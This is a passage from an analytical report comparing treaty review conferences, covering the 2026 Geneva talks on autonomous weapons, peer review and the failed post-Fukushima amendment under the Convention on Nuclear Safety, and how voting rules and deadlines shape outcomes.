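The draft before the 2011 review conference would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones could stay in use if they had a safeguard such as a self-destruct device, and members would have had up to twelve years to stop using newer ones without a safeguard. American officials argued that the protocol would, for the first time, cover the countries outside the 2008 treaty, which held most of the world's stocks. Opponents replied that weapons from before 1980 were already near the end of their useful life. They also feared that a later, weaker treaty would make the newer weapons look legitimate. About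 fifty states, many of them parties to the 2008 treaty, refused to accept the draft, and the talks ended.

The states that blocked agreement in 2011 wanted a stronger rule, whereas in most of the deadlocks at other review conferences a state used the consensus requirement to avoid a new duty. The states blocking agreement in 2011 could accept having none because they already had a stronger rule in another treaty.

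| Text | Main rule | Parties | Position of major military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser protocol, 1995 | No use or transfer of lasers designed to blind | 111 | United States, Russia and China in |
| Revised mines protocol, 1996 | Mines must be detectable, and some must destroy themselves | Just over 100 | United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan in |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer of anti-personnel mines | About 160 | All five of those countries out |
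| Protocol on explosive remnants, 2003 | Clear unexploded munitions and share records | About 100 | United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan in |
| Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer | About 110 | All five of those countries out |
| Draft cluster protocol, 2011 | Ban on munitions made before 1980 | Not adopted | United States, Russia, China and India supported a protocol |

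The separate treaties got rid of far more weapons. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed over 55 million mines. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained about 179 million small bombs. The mines protocol has had no comparable result because it lets armies keep mines that meet its standards.

But the treaties have constrained states outside them much less. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine, and the United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Members can also withdraw. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty.

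### From informal talks to a list of elements

Members of the CCW first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of experts in May 2014. After two more meetings, the 2016 review conference created an expert group open to all members. In 2019 the group completed a list of eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Many members wanted the 2021 review conference to open negotiations, but the conference scheduled only another ten days of meetings for 2022.

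The 2023 annual meeting gave the group the more definite task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", with the 2026 review as its deadline. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and worked from a rolling text, as Tóth had in the biological weapons talks.

Support for negotiating grew during those three years. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, which works with the campaign against these weapons. The convention's 2025 annual meeting, held in between, contributed very little. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and had no general debate.

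The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report describes autonomous weapons as combinations of arms and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening, possibly with lethal results. The description excludes weapons when the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing.

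Because of that exclusion, the talks leave out much of the current military use of AI. WOZ reports that the United States used AI to help select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. One was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died, according to the monitoring group Airwars. If officers approved each of those targets and chose when to strike, the AI systems that helped select them would fall outside the Geneva talks.

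For weapons that do fall within the description, the report lists measures to help armies obey the laws of war:

- Operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation.
- Make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon.
- Guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators trusting the machine too much.

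It also states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. These points are more concrete than the 2019 principles, but the ICRC noted in a working paper that the experts had not agreed on what to prohibit. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support during the talks, but the final text does not include it.

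The ban on blinding lasers is a poor guide to what members can expect from the talks on autonomous weapons. Engineers can add autonomy to drones, missiles, ships and gun turrets, so a definition can't easily separate a small group of unwanted weapons from the rest. Armies already use autonomous functions in combat and expect great advantages from them, which was not true of blinding lasers in 1995.

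### The week of 16 November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric had warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). In 2023 they had asked governments to agree on a ban by 2026.

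Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Russia wanted to change the rules of procedure to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking, and it has raised a similar objection at meetings on biological weapons. Delegates never settled the matter, and from Tuesday they discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public. This kept the talks going, but outsiders could no longer hear which governments objected to what.

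At a reception on Monday evening, Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser on AI, showed a Peruvian colleague a compromise paragraph on his phone. The paragraph opened a path to negotiations and let states decide later whether the agreement would be legally or only politically binding. He then took it to the American and Russian representatives.

Most delegations wanted more than this. Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. A state that is open to negotiations may still reject the result, so the figure probably overstates support for any particular treaty. Still, 98 states make up over three-quarters of the convention's membership, and a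 similar majority was enough to give the chemical weapons inspectors new powers in 2018.

The United States and Russia gave different reasons for opposing a binding mandate. Russia argued that the laws of war already govern these weapons. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States called for a non-binding text, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

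The American point about revision has some merit. The convention's members took eight years from the first Vienna session to the 2003 protocol, and AI changes much faster. But a protocol can have a technical annex that is easier to update than its main rules, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A text that any army may ignore would also do little about the weapons that most worry the other states.

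### The wording of the mandate

Delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes the adopted final document in detail and compares it with the earlier proposals.

| Text | What to write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
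| Proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument, without prejudging its nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The decision does not use the word "negotiate". Thöni told reporters that some countries had objected to it but accepted "elaborate", according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026). The expert group is to draw up an instrument that spells out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how to implement those laws. The group must also consider whether the laws need to be written down in more detail or developed further.

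The group's 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must agree on the report by consensus, so any government that opposed a binding mandate in 2026 can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

The mandate has still changed in substance since 2023. The group then had to collect elements that an instrument might contain. Now it has two years, instead of three, to write the instrument, starting from elements that the review conference has formally endorsed. But the new mandate keeps unchanged the words about not prejudging the instrument's nature, which were the main point in dispute.

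The conference also gave the convention's support unit one more full-time post and estimated the cost of ten meeting days at $348,700. The final document records that members did not formally consider how the convention and its protocols were working, could not adopt the agenda or the rules of procedure, and could not agree on the opening part of a declaration. It does not name the states that objected.

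Members probably did not need a review conference for this decision, because the annual meeting had set the group's previous mandate and could have set this one. The review conference did provide a deadline. The experts had worked towards November 2026 for three years, and even governments that disliked the idea of a treaty had an interest in avoiding blame if the talks produced nothing.

### The Swiss defence and the campaigners' criticism

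The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a significant step forward that proved progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions, but acknowledged that the main work was still to come. It said that because the convention works by consensus, members could not immediately agree on the binding mandate most of them wanted, so they would settle the legal form at the end. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), which reports the ministry's reaction, adds that Thöni had worked out the mandate with the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer Salcedo.

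Wollenmann argued for the forum on the grounds that the talks are one of the last processes on the laws of war in which the United States, China and Russia still cooperate, and he considered that cooperation valuable in itself.

Campaigners thought the mandate conceded too much. Stop Killer Robots called it watered down and said it did not really open the way to a binding instrument. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it lacked the urgent steps that fast-moving technology required. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it also saw a strong signal in the number of states that had spoken in favour of one. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a note by a Swiss professor of international law, reports that campaigners called the outcome the lowest common denominator.

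The two sides agree on most of the facts but compare the outcome with different alternatives. The Swiss are right that members moved forward if the alternative was another renewal of the old mandate, like the one in 2021, but the result is a postponement compared with what the ICRC and three-quarters of the members asked for. The talks will have lasted fourteen years by the time the group reports, whereas the formal work on blinding lasers took less than two.

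### Whether to move the talks to the General Assembly

On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's members to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote raised the question of why the sponsors did not negotiate in the Assembly instead of continuing to ask the CCW to act.

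Supporters of moving the autonomous weapons talks to the UN General Assembly can cite the Arms Trade Treaty as a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty at a UN conference in March 2013. Its supporters then took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also includes some 65 states that are outside the CCW, and a treaty written there could cover police and border forces as well as armies, whereas the CCW covers only armed conflict.

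The strongest argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons is that the countries most likely to build and use them might refuse to join. 日本時事新聞 makes this point about Japan. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a treaty without them would bind Japan but not these neighbours. The war in Ukraine has shown that the danger is real, since neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty restrained the Russian army.

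A CCW protocol would not solve this problem by itself, because the United States and Russia could join the consensus on a text and never ratify it. They can avoid new duties by not ratifying, but the veto also lets them stop other members from using the convention to set a standard that would embarrass them. Their participation in the Geneva talks is most useful if it leads them to accept rules they would otherwise reject, and so far they have accepted general principles and a list of measures.

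The sponsors of a treaty also have to consider whether its rules would work in practice. Officers and weapons engineers attend the expert group and can explain what a limit on time or area would mean for a real system. A treaty drafted without the leading military powers might contain rules that are clear in principle but haven't been tested against the weapons. The negotiators of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties avoided this problem because many of their countries' armies had used the weapons.

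The choice need not be final. The United States changed its position on cluster munitions in 2007 only after Norway had begun a rival process, so preparing a rival process on autonomous weapons might help the Geneva talks too. Supporters of a treaty could let the expert group hold its first sessions, on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, while they draft a resolution for the Assembly to open negotiations if the 2028 report does not recommend a protocol. Waiting for the next review conference would delay the decision until 2031.

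## Convention on Nuclear Safety: peer review and the amendment refused after Fukushima

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the only one of the five treaties that does not deal with weapons. Governments negotiated it after accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979) and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), and it entered into force in October 1996. It applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. Each member must have safety laws and a regulator, hold plant operators responsible for safety, and prepare for emergencies. The articles on siting, design, construction and operation set general aims but no technical limits.

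Members review one another under the treaty, which does not provide for inspections. The IAEA runs the review meetings, but its safeguards inspectors play no part. Article 5, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), requires each member to report before every meeting on how it has carried out its obligations. Article 21 allows no more than three years between meetings. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, had to create their reporting duty at a review conference, eleven years after that treaty took effect.

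### How one review cycle works

The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) sets out the timetable:

1. About 19 months before the meeting, members elect officers and divide into country groups. Each group mixes countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. No officer serves in the group that reviews their own country.
2. Seven and a half months before, each member submits a national report, which its regulator should write with the plant operators.
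3. Members have another three and a half months to send written questions about any other country's report. Answers are due a month before the meeting.
4. In the first week of the meeting, each country presents its report to its group and takes more questions. The group then agrees by consensus on a written review of that country, which one of the officers has drafted in advance.
5. In the second week, the groups' findings go to all members, who can comment on them.

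A group can credit a country with a "good practice", or with an "area of good performance" if the country has made an improvement. It can also record a "challenge" the country still has to deal with, or make a "suggestion". In its next report, the country should explain what it has done about the challenges and suggestions.

France's part in the 2026 cycle shows the work involved. The French regulator sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries and received over 240 questions, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). France's review group credited it with one good practice, a plan for finding enough skilled workers, and nine areas of good performance. The group also identified two issues for the regulator: how to review several applications for new reactors at once, and whether old reactors can run for more than 60 years.

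### The meetings of 2023 and 2026

The figures below come from the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2023) and the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 91 | 98 |
| Members attending | 81 | 87 |
| Members that sent no report | 8 | 13 |
| Members that sent a report late | 9 | 11 |
| Members that asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,112 | 5,481 |
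| Questions left unanswered | 72 | 79 |
| Good practices and areas of good performance | 256 | 229 |
| Challenges and suggestions | 262 | 221 |

About 87 per cent of the convention's members reported in 2026, compared with 60 per cent under the Biological Weapons Convention in its best year. None of the 13 members that failed to report has a nuclear power plant. Governments also read one another's reports well enough to ask thousands of questions about them, whereas most officials polled about the biological weapons reports said they hardly ever opened another country's. The quality of the exchange varies, and in 2023 members complained that some answers had no technical substance.

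The 2026 meeting ended on 24 April with a summary report that members adopted by consensus, despite the war in Ukraine. Russia had tried to report on the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant as if it were a Russian installation. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this and argued that only Ukraine could report on the plant. A dispute over the same plant had prevented consensus at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2022.

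Members kept most of the dispute out of the common text. The summary report mentions one unnamed member that lost control of an installation in an armed conflict, and a footnote refers readers to the conflicting statements in the president's own report, which members do not have to adopt. In 2023, 41 members had put their condemnation of Russia in a separate statement, published in the UK government's *Ukraine* (2023). The resulting summary was bland, and in EEAS's *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), a group of states regretted that it did not accurately reflect the discussions. But the groups that review individual countries had already agreed on their reviews, so a quarrel over the summary put less at risk than one over an NPT final document.

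### New guidelines under an unchanged treaty

Three documents govern the reviews: the rules of procedure, the guidelines on the review process and the guidelines on national reports. Members can change them by consensus at any review meeting or extraordinary meeting, and no parliament has to ratify the result. They have done so often, and by April 2026 the guidelines on the review process were in their ninth revision.

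Some of the changes have made the process more open. For years most governments kept their reports confidential. Since the 2017 meeting, the IAEA has published each report within 90 days of the meeting unless the country objects. No country objected after the 2017 meeting, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. Biological weapons reports, by contrast, stay closed unless a state chooses to publish them.

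Members have also changed the reviews themselves. At the 2017 meeting they introduced a category called "areas of good performance" to give countries credit for improving, according to the Canadian regulator (CNSC 2017). At an extraordinary meeting in 2024, they shortened the country sessions and introduced checklists to make the groups' judgements more consistent. In 2026 they found that the groups' judgements were still inconsistent.

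A meeting can also add subjects to the next round of reports. In 2026 members named artificial intelligence as one of five common issues. They agreed that plant operators must keep the main responsibility for safety and that human oversight is essential. The president recommended that members describe their position on all five issues in their reports for the next meeting, in April 2029.

Members have not even kept to the treaty's own timetable. They cancelled the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic and combined it with the next one, which left six years between the 2017 and 2023 meetings. They then scheduled the 2026 meeting slightly more than three years after the 2023 one and agreed that this should not set a precedent.

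### Switzerland's proposal after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 160,000 people fled. At a regular review meeting within weeks, the convention's members decided to hold an extraordinary meeting in August 2012 to share lessons from the accident and check whether the convention was still adequate. In 2012 they observed that, because the accident had displaced people and contaminated land, every national regulator should look for ways to prevent and limit severe accidents.

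In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the treaty, which covers design and construction. New plants would have to be built to prevent accidents and to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination of land outside the plant. The same aims would apply to plants already in operation, which would have been the most expensive part of the proposal.

At the review meeting that ended in April 2014, members voted by the necessary two-thirds majority to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference within a year. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them by calling a vote, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. The Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, acknowledged in *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014) that some governments agreed with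 the content but did not want to amend the convention.

The conference could have adopted the amendment with the votes of 52 of the 77 parties, a two-thirds majority. But governments preparing for the conference in an informal working group thought it should decide by consensus, which gave opponents a veto they did not have under the treaty.

### Why the United States and others opposed it

The United States, Russia and Canada opposed the amendment. According to Dahl's Reuters report, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, a senior American official compared it to putting a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen. The official predicted that the amendment would divide members and occupy them for years when they should be working on actual safety problems. National parliaments would take a long time to ratify it, and some might refuse. Some diplomats also feared that a stricter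 treaty would put off countries already reluctant to take a full part in the reviews (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

Money also mattered. The French operator EDF was spending about $13 billion on extra safety features for 59 reactors, or roughly $220 million each, including bunkers for back-up power. American companies expected to spend about $3 billion on portable generators and cooling reserves for about 100 reactors, or roughly $30 million each. Cheap natural gas was already putting financial pressure on American nuclear plants, and an international rule closer to the French approach would have made the American approach look inadequate.

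The objection about delay was sound, but it didn't justify rejecting the amendment, because members could have adopted it and followed its principles voluntarily while parliaments considered it. The argument about participation is harder to dismiss, because some of the 21 members the convention has gained since 2015 might have stayed out of a more demanding treaty. Most of those new members, though, have no reactors to upgrade.

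### The declaration adopted in its place

The conference met in Vienna for one day, on 9 February 2015. Its president was the Argentine ambassador Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA. He saw no prospect of consensus on the amendment, so he had prepared a political declaration, which members adopted unanimously. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that they "thoroughly considered" the Swiss text. In *Statement by Mr Foo Kok Jwee, Ambassador and Resident Representative of Singapore*, Foo (2015) regretted that they had been unable to discuss it at the conference. Both accounts may be fair, since the working group had spent seven months on the proposal before the conference opened.

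| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratified it | A political commitment by all members |
| New plants | Prevent accidents, limit their effects and avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off site | Prevent accidents, limit such releases, and avoid releases that come early or are large enough to need long-term protective measures |
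| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied", to identify and make appropriate improvements | Regular safety assessments, followed by "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner" |
| Follow-up | The convention's ordinary reviews | Special attention in national reports and at every later review meeting |

The declaration is more precise than the Swiss amendment about how to find weaknesses in an old plant, because it calls for assessments throughout the plant's life, but it is weaker on what must be done about them. Under the declaration, a regulator can accept that an improvement would reduce the danger and still decide that it costs too much to be reasonable. The Swiss wording also had a loophole, the word "appropriate", and some governments complained that the amendment left the technical meaning of an upgrade unclear. But it applied the objectives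 directly to existing plants, so a government would have found it harder to defend doing nothing.

According to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, the declaration fell short of Switzerland's original goal of making operators install back-up systems to contain radioactive material. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator ENSI, defended the compromise in the agency's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. He said a vote might have succeeded, but mainly with the support of countries that had no reactors or already had similar rules. The United States, China and India could have declined to ratify, leaving a large share of the world's reactors outside the new rule.

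Wanner was probably right about the reactors, but a binding amendment would have given campaigners and neighbouring countries a legal standard to cite, as the landmine treaty did. The European Union had separately adopted a directive in July 2014 requiring upgrades at existing plants, so the binding rule came from a smaller group of governments that already agreed with one another.

### What later reports show

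Members have kept the promise to report. At the 2017 meeting, they concluded that most members' national requirements reflected the declaration's principles and that most countries with nuclear plants had no difficulty addressing those principles. By 2023, all but one of the countries operating plants had covered the principles in their reports, and the remaining country explained its position in person. The 2026 summary report states that national reports "confirmed continued alignment".

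This evidence is little help in judging whether the declaration made plants safer. The summaries do not count upgrades or name countries that postponed them. Governments also had many other reasons to act after Fukushima. Grossi told the 2015 conference that nearly all members with nuclear plants had already reassessed their safety or promised to. In 2026 France's group praised France's efforts to bring its older reactors as close as possible to the safety of new ones, which is what Switzerland had wanted. But France had begun spending on this before the declaration.

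### Whether peer review makes plants safer

Peer review can improve safety without new law. When President Bill Clinton asked the Senate to approve the convention, he argued that having to show other countries how they were complying would encourage governments to improve safety at home (Clinton (1995)). Mikuláš Turner, Slovakia's contact for the convention, says in the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety* that self-assessment and review together lead his country to areas it can improve. A regulator that has to answer 240 questions from foreign experts may well notice problems that its own staff have grown used to. Countries building their first plants, such as Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye, can also learn from others' mistakes before they begin operating.

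Critics can point to Japan. Documents that Bloomberg obtained through a freedom of information request show that other members criticised Japan at the 2008 meeting, the last before the accident, for being slow to reform a reporting system that had used falsified inspection data. They also urged it to review how well its reactors could withstand earthquakes. The warning concerned natural hazards and the honesty of safety records, though it did not predict the tsunami flooding that knocked out Fukushima's emergency power. Three years later, Japan's peers could only repeat it.

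The procedure also protects the country under review. It belongs to the group that must agree on its review, so it can resist harsh wording, although the review should record disagreements. The discussions are confidential, and in 2005 a former French envoy, Jean-Pierre Clausner, called the secrecy "shocking". Publishing the national reports has since met part of his complaint, but only 12 of the 98 members had put theirs on the IAEA's website by the 2026 meeting, so journalists and campaigners in most countries could not use that site to press for answers beforehand.

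Secrecy has a purpose, because a regulator may be franker about a weak operator if its comments will not be made public. The lack of on-site checks is harder to defend. The IAEA offers separate missions in which foreign experts visit plants or examine a regulator's work. In 2023 members encouraged one another to invite these missions regularly, but countries can still decline them. Making them compulsory would address the main weakness of the reviews, which is that members judge one another largely on what each government chooses to report.

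## What the cases share and where they differ

Members of the five treaties have held 41 regular reviews since 1975 and agreed on a final document at 33 of them, or 80 per cent. But the treaties whose reviews most often agreed on a final document are not the ones whose organisations gained the most power.

| Treaty | Reviews held | Reviews with an agreed final document | Strongest result of a review | Where members made the largest gain |
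|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 9 | 9 (100%) | Yearly reports, from 1986 | Review conference |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 11 | 5 (45%) | Permanent extension, 1995 | Governing board of the IAEA (wider inspections) |
| Chemical weapons | 5 | 3 (60%) | Call for two action plans, 2003 | Special session of the yearly conference (naming attackers) |
| Conventional weapons | 7 | 7 (100%) | Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Separate treaty (landmines) |
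| Nuclear safety | 9 | 9 (100%) | More open peer review | Review meeting |

The third column counts any substantive text that members adopted together, even if it covers only future work. The last column involves some judgement. For example, the 1995 decision kept the nuclear treaty's existing duties in force, while the IAEA's board gave inspectors new powers.

### Why counting final documents misleads

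If the definition also requires the document to contain an agreed review of the past, the total falls from nine to seven for the biological treaty and from five to three for the nuclear treaty.

The number of agreed documents is also a poor measure of what members gained. Members of the conventional weapons treaty have ended every review with a document but have added no new law since 2003. Members of the chemical weapons treaty failed to agree at two reviews, but in the same period they gained the power to name attackers.

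Presidents can also seek agreement by deleting disputed passages, as Do Hung Viet did with the 2026 nuclear text. Before the result, Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said the text was becoming "less and less anchored in the realities of current conflicts" (Arab News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail*). If the United States and Iran had accepted it, the conference would have counted as a success despite producing a weaker text than those of 2000 and 2010.

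### Voting rules and the willingness to use them

The two largest gains in power came from bodies that can vote, the IAEA's board and the chemical treaty's conference. Sommerer and colleagues also found an advantage for majority voting when they compared 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011. They measured the yearly growth in output of each one's main decision-making body. Organisations that allowed majority decisions performed better on this measure, even after accounting for other features of their design. The measure has the same weakness as counting final documents, because it records how much members decided but not what resulted. States may also accept majority voting mainly where they already trust one another.

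Rules that allow voting do not ensure that governments vote. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never adopted a review's outcome by vote. A proposed amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety needed the support of only two-thirds of the parties, but governments sought consensus and the amendment failed. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have voted at the 2018 and 2023 reviews but did not.

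This reluctance extends beyond arms control. Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. She argues that this made their decisions more opaque.

Members have also acted by consensus to ban blinding lasers, create the yearly biological reports and add nerve agents to the chemical schedules. The laser ban and the reports placed little burden on governments, and the nerve agents were added in a trade that gave Russia its own additions. Voting matters most when a proposal would hurt a particular state and nobody can offer it anything in return, as with the investigation of Syria.

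### The arithmetic of the veto

If each of *n* states independently blocks a text with probability *p*, the chance of consensus is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10 per cent, five states reach consensus 59 per cent of the time and twenty states 12 per cent of the time.

If each state has the same 10 per cent chance of voting against and none abstains, five states adopt the text by a two-thirds vote 92 per cent of the time, and twenty states do so more than 99 per cent of the time. A larger membership therefore makes consensus less likely but can make adoption by vote more likely, because a few unexpected opponents can no longer block the text. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, also treat the size of an organisation's membership and the range of policies it covers as two basic features that constrain how far states give up their vetoes.

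The model greatly underestimates the chance of consensus at real conferences. For the 189 members of the biological weapons treaty, it puts that chance at less than one in 400 million, yet members have adopted a document at every review. The estimate is too low because most states would almost never block alone, and the states that might block do not act independently of one another.

Some states act in blocs. If the twenty states form four blocs of five, and each bloc always acts together, the chance of consensus rises from 12 to 66 per cent, because the president needs agreement from four blocs instead of twenty separate states.

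Incompatible demands have the opposite effect. Suppose that one wording makes the United States block and the other makes Iran block, and that the conference president is equally likely to choose either. Each state then blocks half the time. If their decisions were independent, consensus would succeed 25 per cent of the time, but here it always fails because one of them always blocks. In 2026 two governments blocked a text that about 190 others might have let through, and changes to the other paragraphs would not have prevented this.

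Relations between governments also vary over time. Suppose that relations are good in three years out of four, when each of the twenty states has a 2 per cent chance of blocking consensus, and bad in the fourth, when the chance is 34 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but consensus now succeeds half the time, almost always in the good years. If bad years come in long stretches, failures come in runs, as they have at the last three nuclear reviews. Members on a five-year timetable cannot wait for a better moment, and two or three reviews in a row can fall within the same bad period.

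Finally, a president can lower *p* by weakening the draft, so a high rate of agreement may mean only that members have stopped trying to agree on anything difficult.

### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

The decision on extending the nuclear treaty is the best evidence that a deadline produces concessions. Deadlines also helped negotiators finish the test-ban treaty and the blinding laser protocol. But the biological weapons protocol failed despite its 2001 deadline, and organisers missed the 2012 date for a meeting on the Middle East.

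A deadline puts pressure only on members that would lose if nothing were decided. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted the treaty to continue and had reason to make concessions for a secure result. In 2001 the United States preferred no protocol to the one on offer, so the deadline put no pressure on it. In 2017 Russia vetoed a Security Council renewal of the joint investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, and gained when the investigation's mandate expired.

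An expiry date can therefore destroy an arrangement as easily as strengthen it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have renewed its support unit every time the mandate ran out, including at the unsuccessful 2016 review, because few governments wanted to be responsible for closing it. But they added only one post in fifteen years.

Research on other treaties suggests that planning for change helps. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, studied 371 multilateral environmental agreements with event history analysis, a method for estimating what makes an event more or less likely at a given time. Members adapted their agreements more often when the original text had anticipated later changes and when the agreement had well-developed institutions. They also did so more often when few original signatories had ratified and when many other states had joined later.

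Those results measure how often members made changes, not how important the changes were. Governments that expect to revise an agreement are also more likely to include clauses for doing so, so the clauses may not have caused all of the later changes. The same caution applies to Koremenos's findings on end dates.

### Standing bodies

The IAEA's board could respond to Iraq within months, and the chemical treaty's members met in special session 28 days after a request. A conference held every five years cannot act that quickly. Permanent staff matter as much as the meetings, because someone has to carry out the decisions. When the chemical treaty's members voted to identify attackers, they already had inspectors, laboratories and a budget.

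In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall offers a more general reason why such organisations do better. He argues that the main obstacle to good performance is governments using an organisation for narrow national purposes, rather than officials exceeding their instructions. Organisations with more freedom from governments in setting policy should therefore perform better. He tested this on what he describes as the first quantitative data set on how international organisations perform. His explanation fits the IAEA and the OPCW, though governments may also allow more freedom to organisations that already do well.

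A yearly meeting without real authority adds much less. The biological treaty's members closed their 2025 meeting on its first day, and the conventional weapons treaty's members finished theirs in 31 minutes. Review conferences have also produced important results without a standing body, including the reports under the biological treaty and the ban on blinding lasers. In these cases, governments were mostly asked to supply information or give something up, which they could do without an international staff, whereas inspections and investigations need an organisation to carry them out.

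### Shocks that unite members and shocks that divide them

Shocks sometimes led governments to strengthen treaties, but not always. Governments accepted wider inspections because of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and the attacks in Salisbury and Douma led to the 2018 vote. But governments did not revive the biological weapons protocol after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant prevented agreement at the 2022 nuclear review. Members banned blinding lasers before any disaster had occurred. The biological reports came seven years after the deaths in Sverdlovsk, so if that shock had any effect, it was slow.

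A shock seems to help when the governments whose consent is needed blame the same state or draw the same lesson. After its defeat, Iraq had few defenders on the IAEA's board. In 2022 the nuclear treaty's members wanted to criticise Russia, which had a veto. The chemical treaty's members were just as divided in 2018, but the majority did not need Russia's consent.

The nuclear inspections and the power to name attackers both came after a shock, from a body that had staff and could vote, so these two cases cannot show which condition mattered most. Fukushima is a rough comparison. Members had again suffered a shock, could have voted and had the IAEA's staff to support the reviews, but they preferred consensus and adopted a declaration instead of an amendment. This suggests that willingness to vote made a difference, although the cost of upgrading reactors also set the Fukushima case apart.

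### Agreement among the major powers

A review can fail even when the largest powers want it to succeed, though many diplomats assume otherwise. American and Soviet cooperation helped the nuclear review of 1985. But in 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India all supported a protocol on cluster munitions, and about fifty smaller states blocked it because they had a stronger treaty of their own. In 2026 the five nuclear powers worked together to remove disarmament commitments from the draft, and the conference still failed over Iran.

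The major powers' agreement is not always necessary either. Members of the chemical weapons treaty outvoted Russia and China in 2018, and the landmine treaty took effect without the United States, Russia or China.

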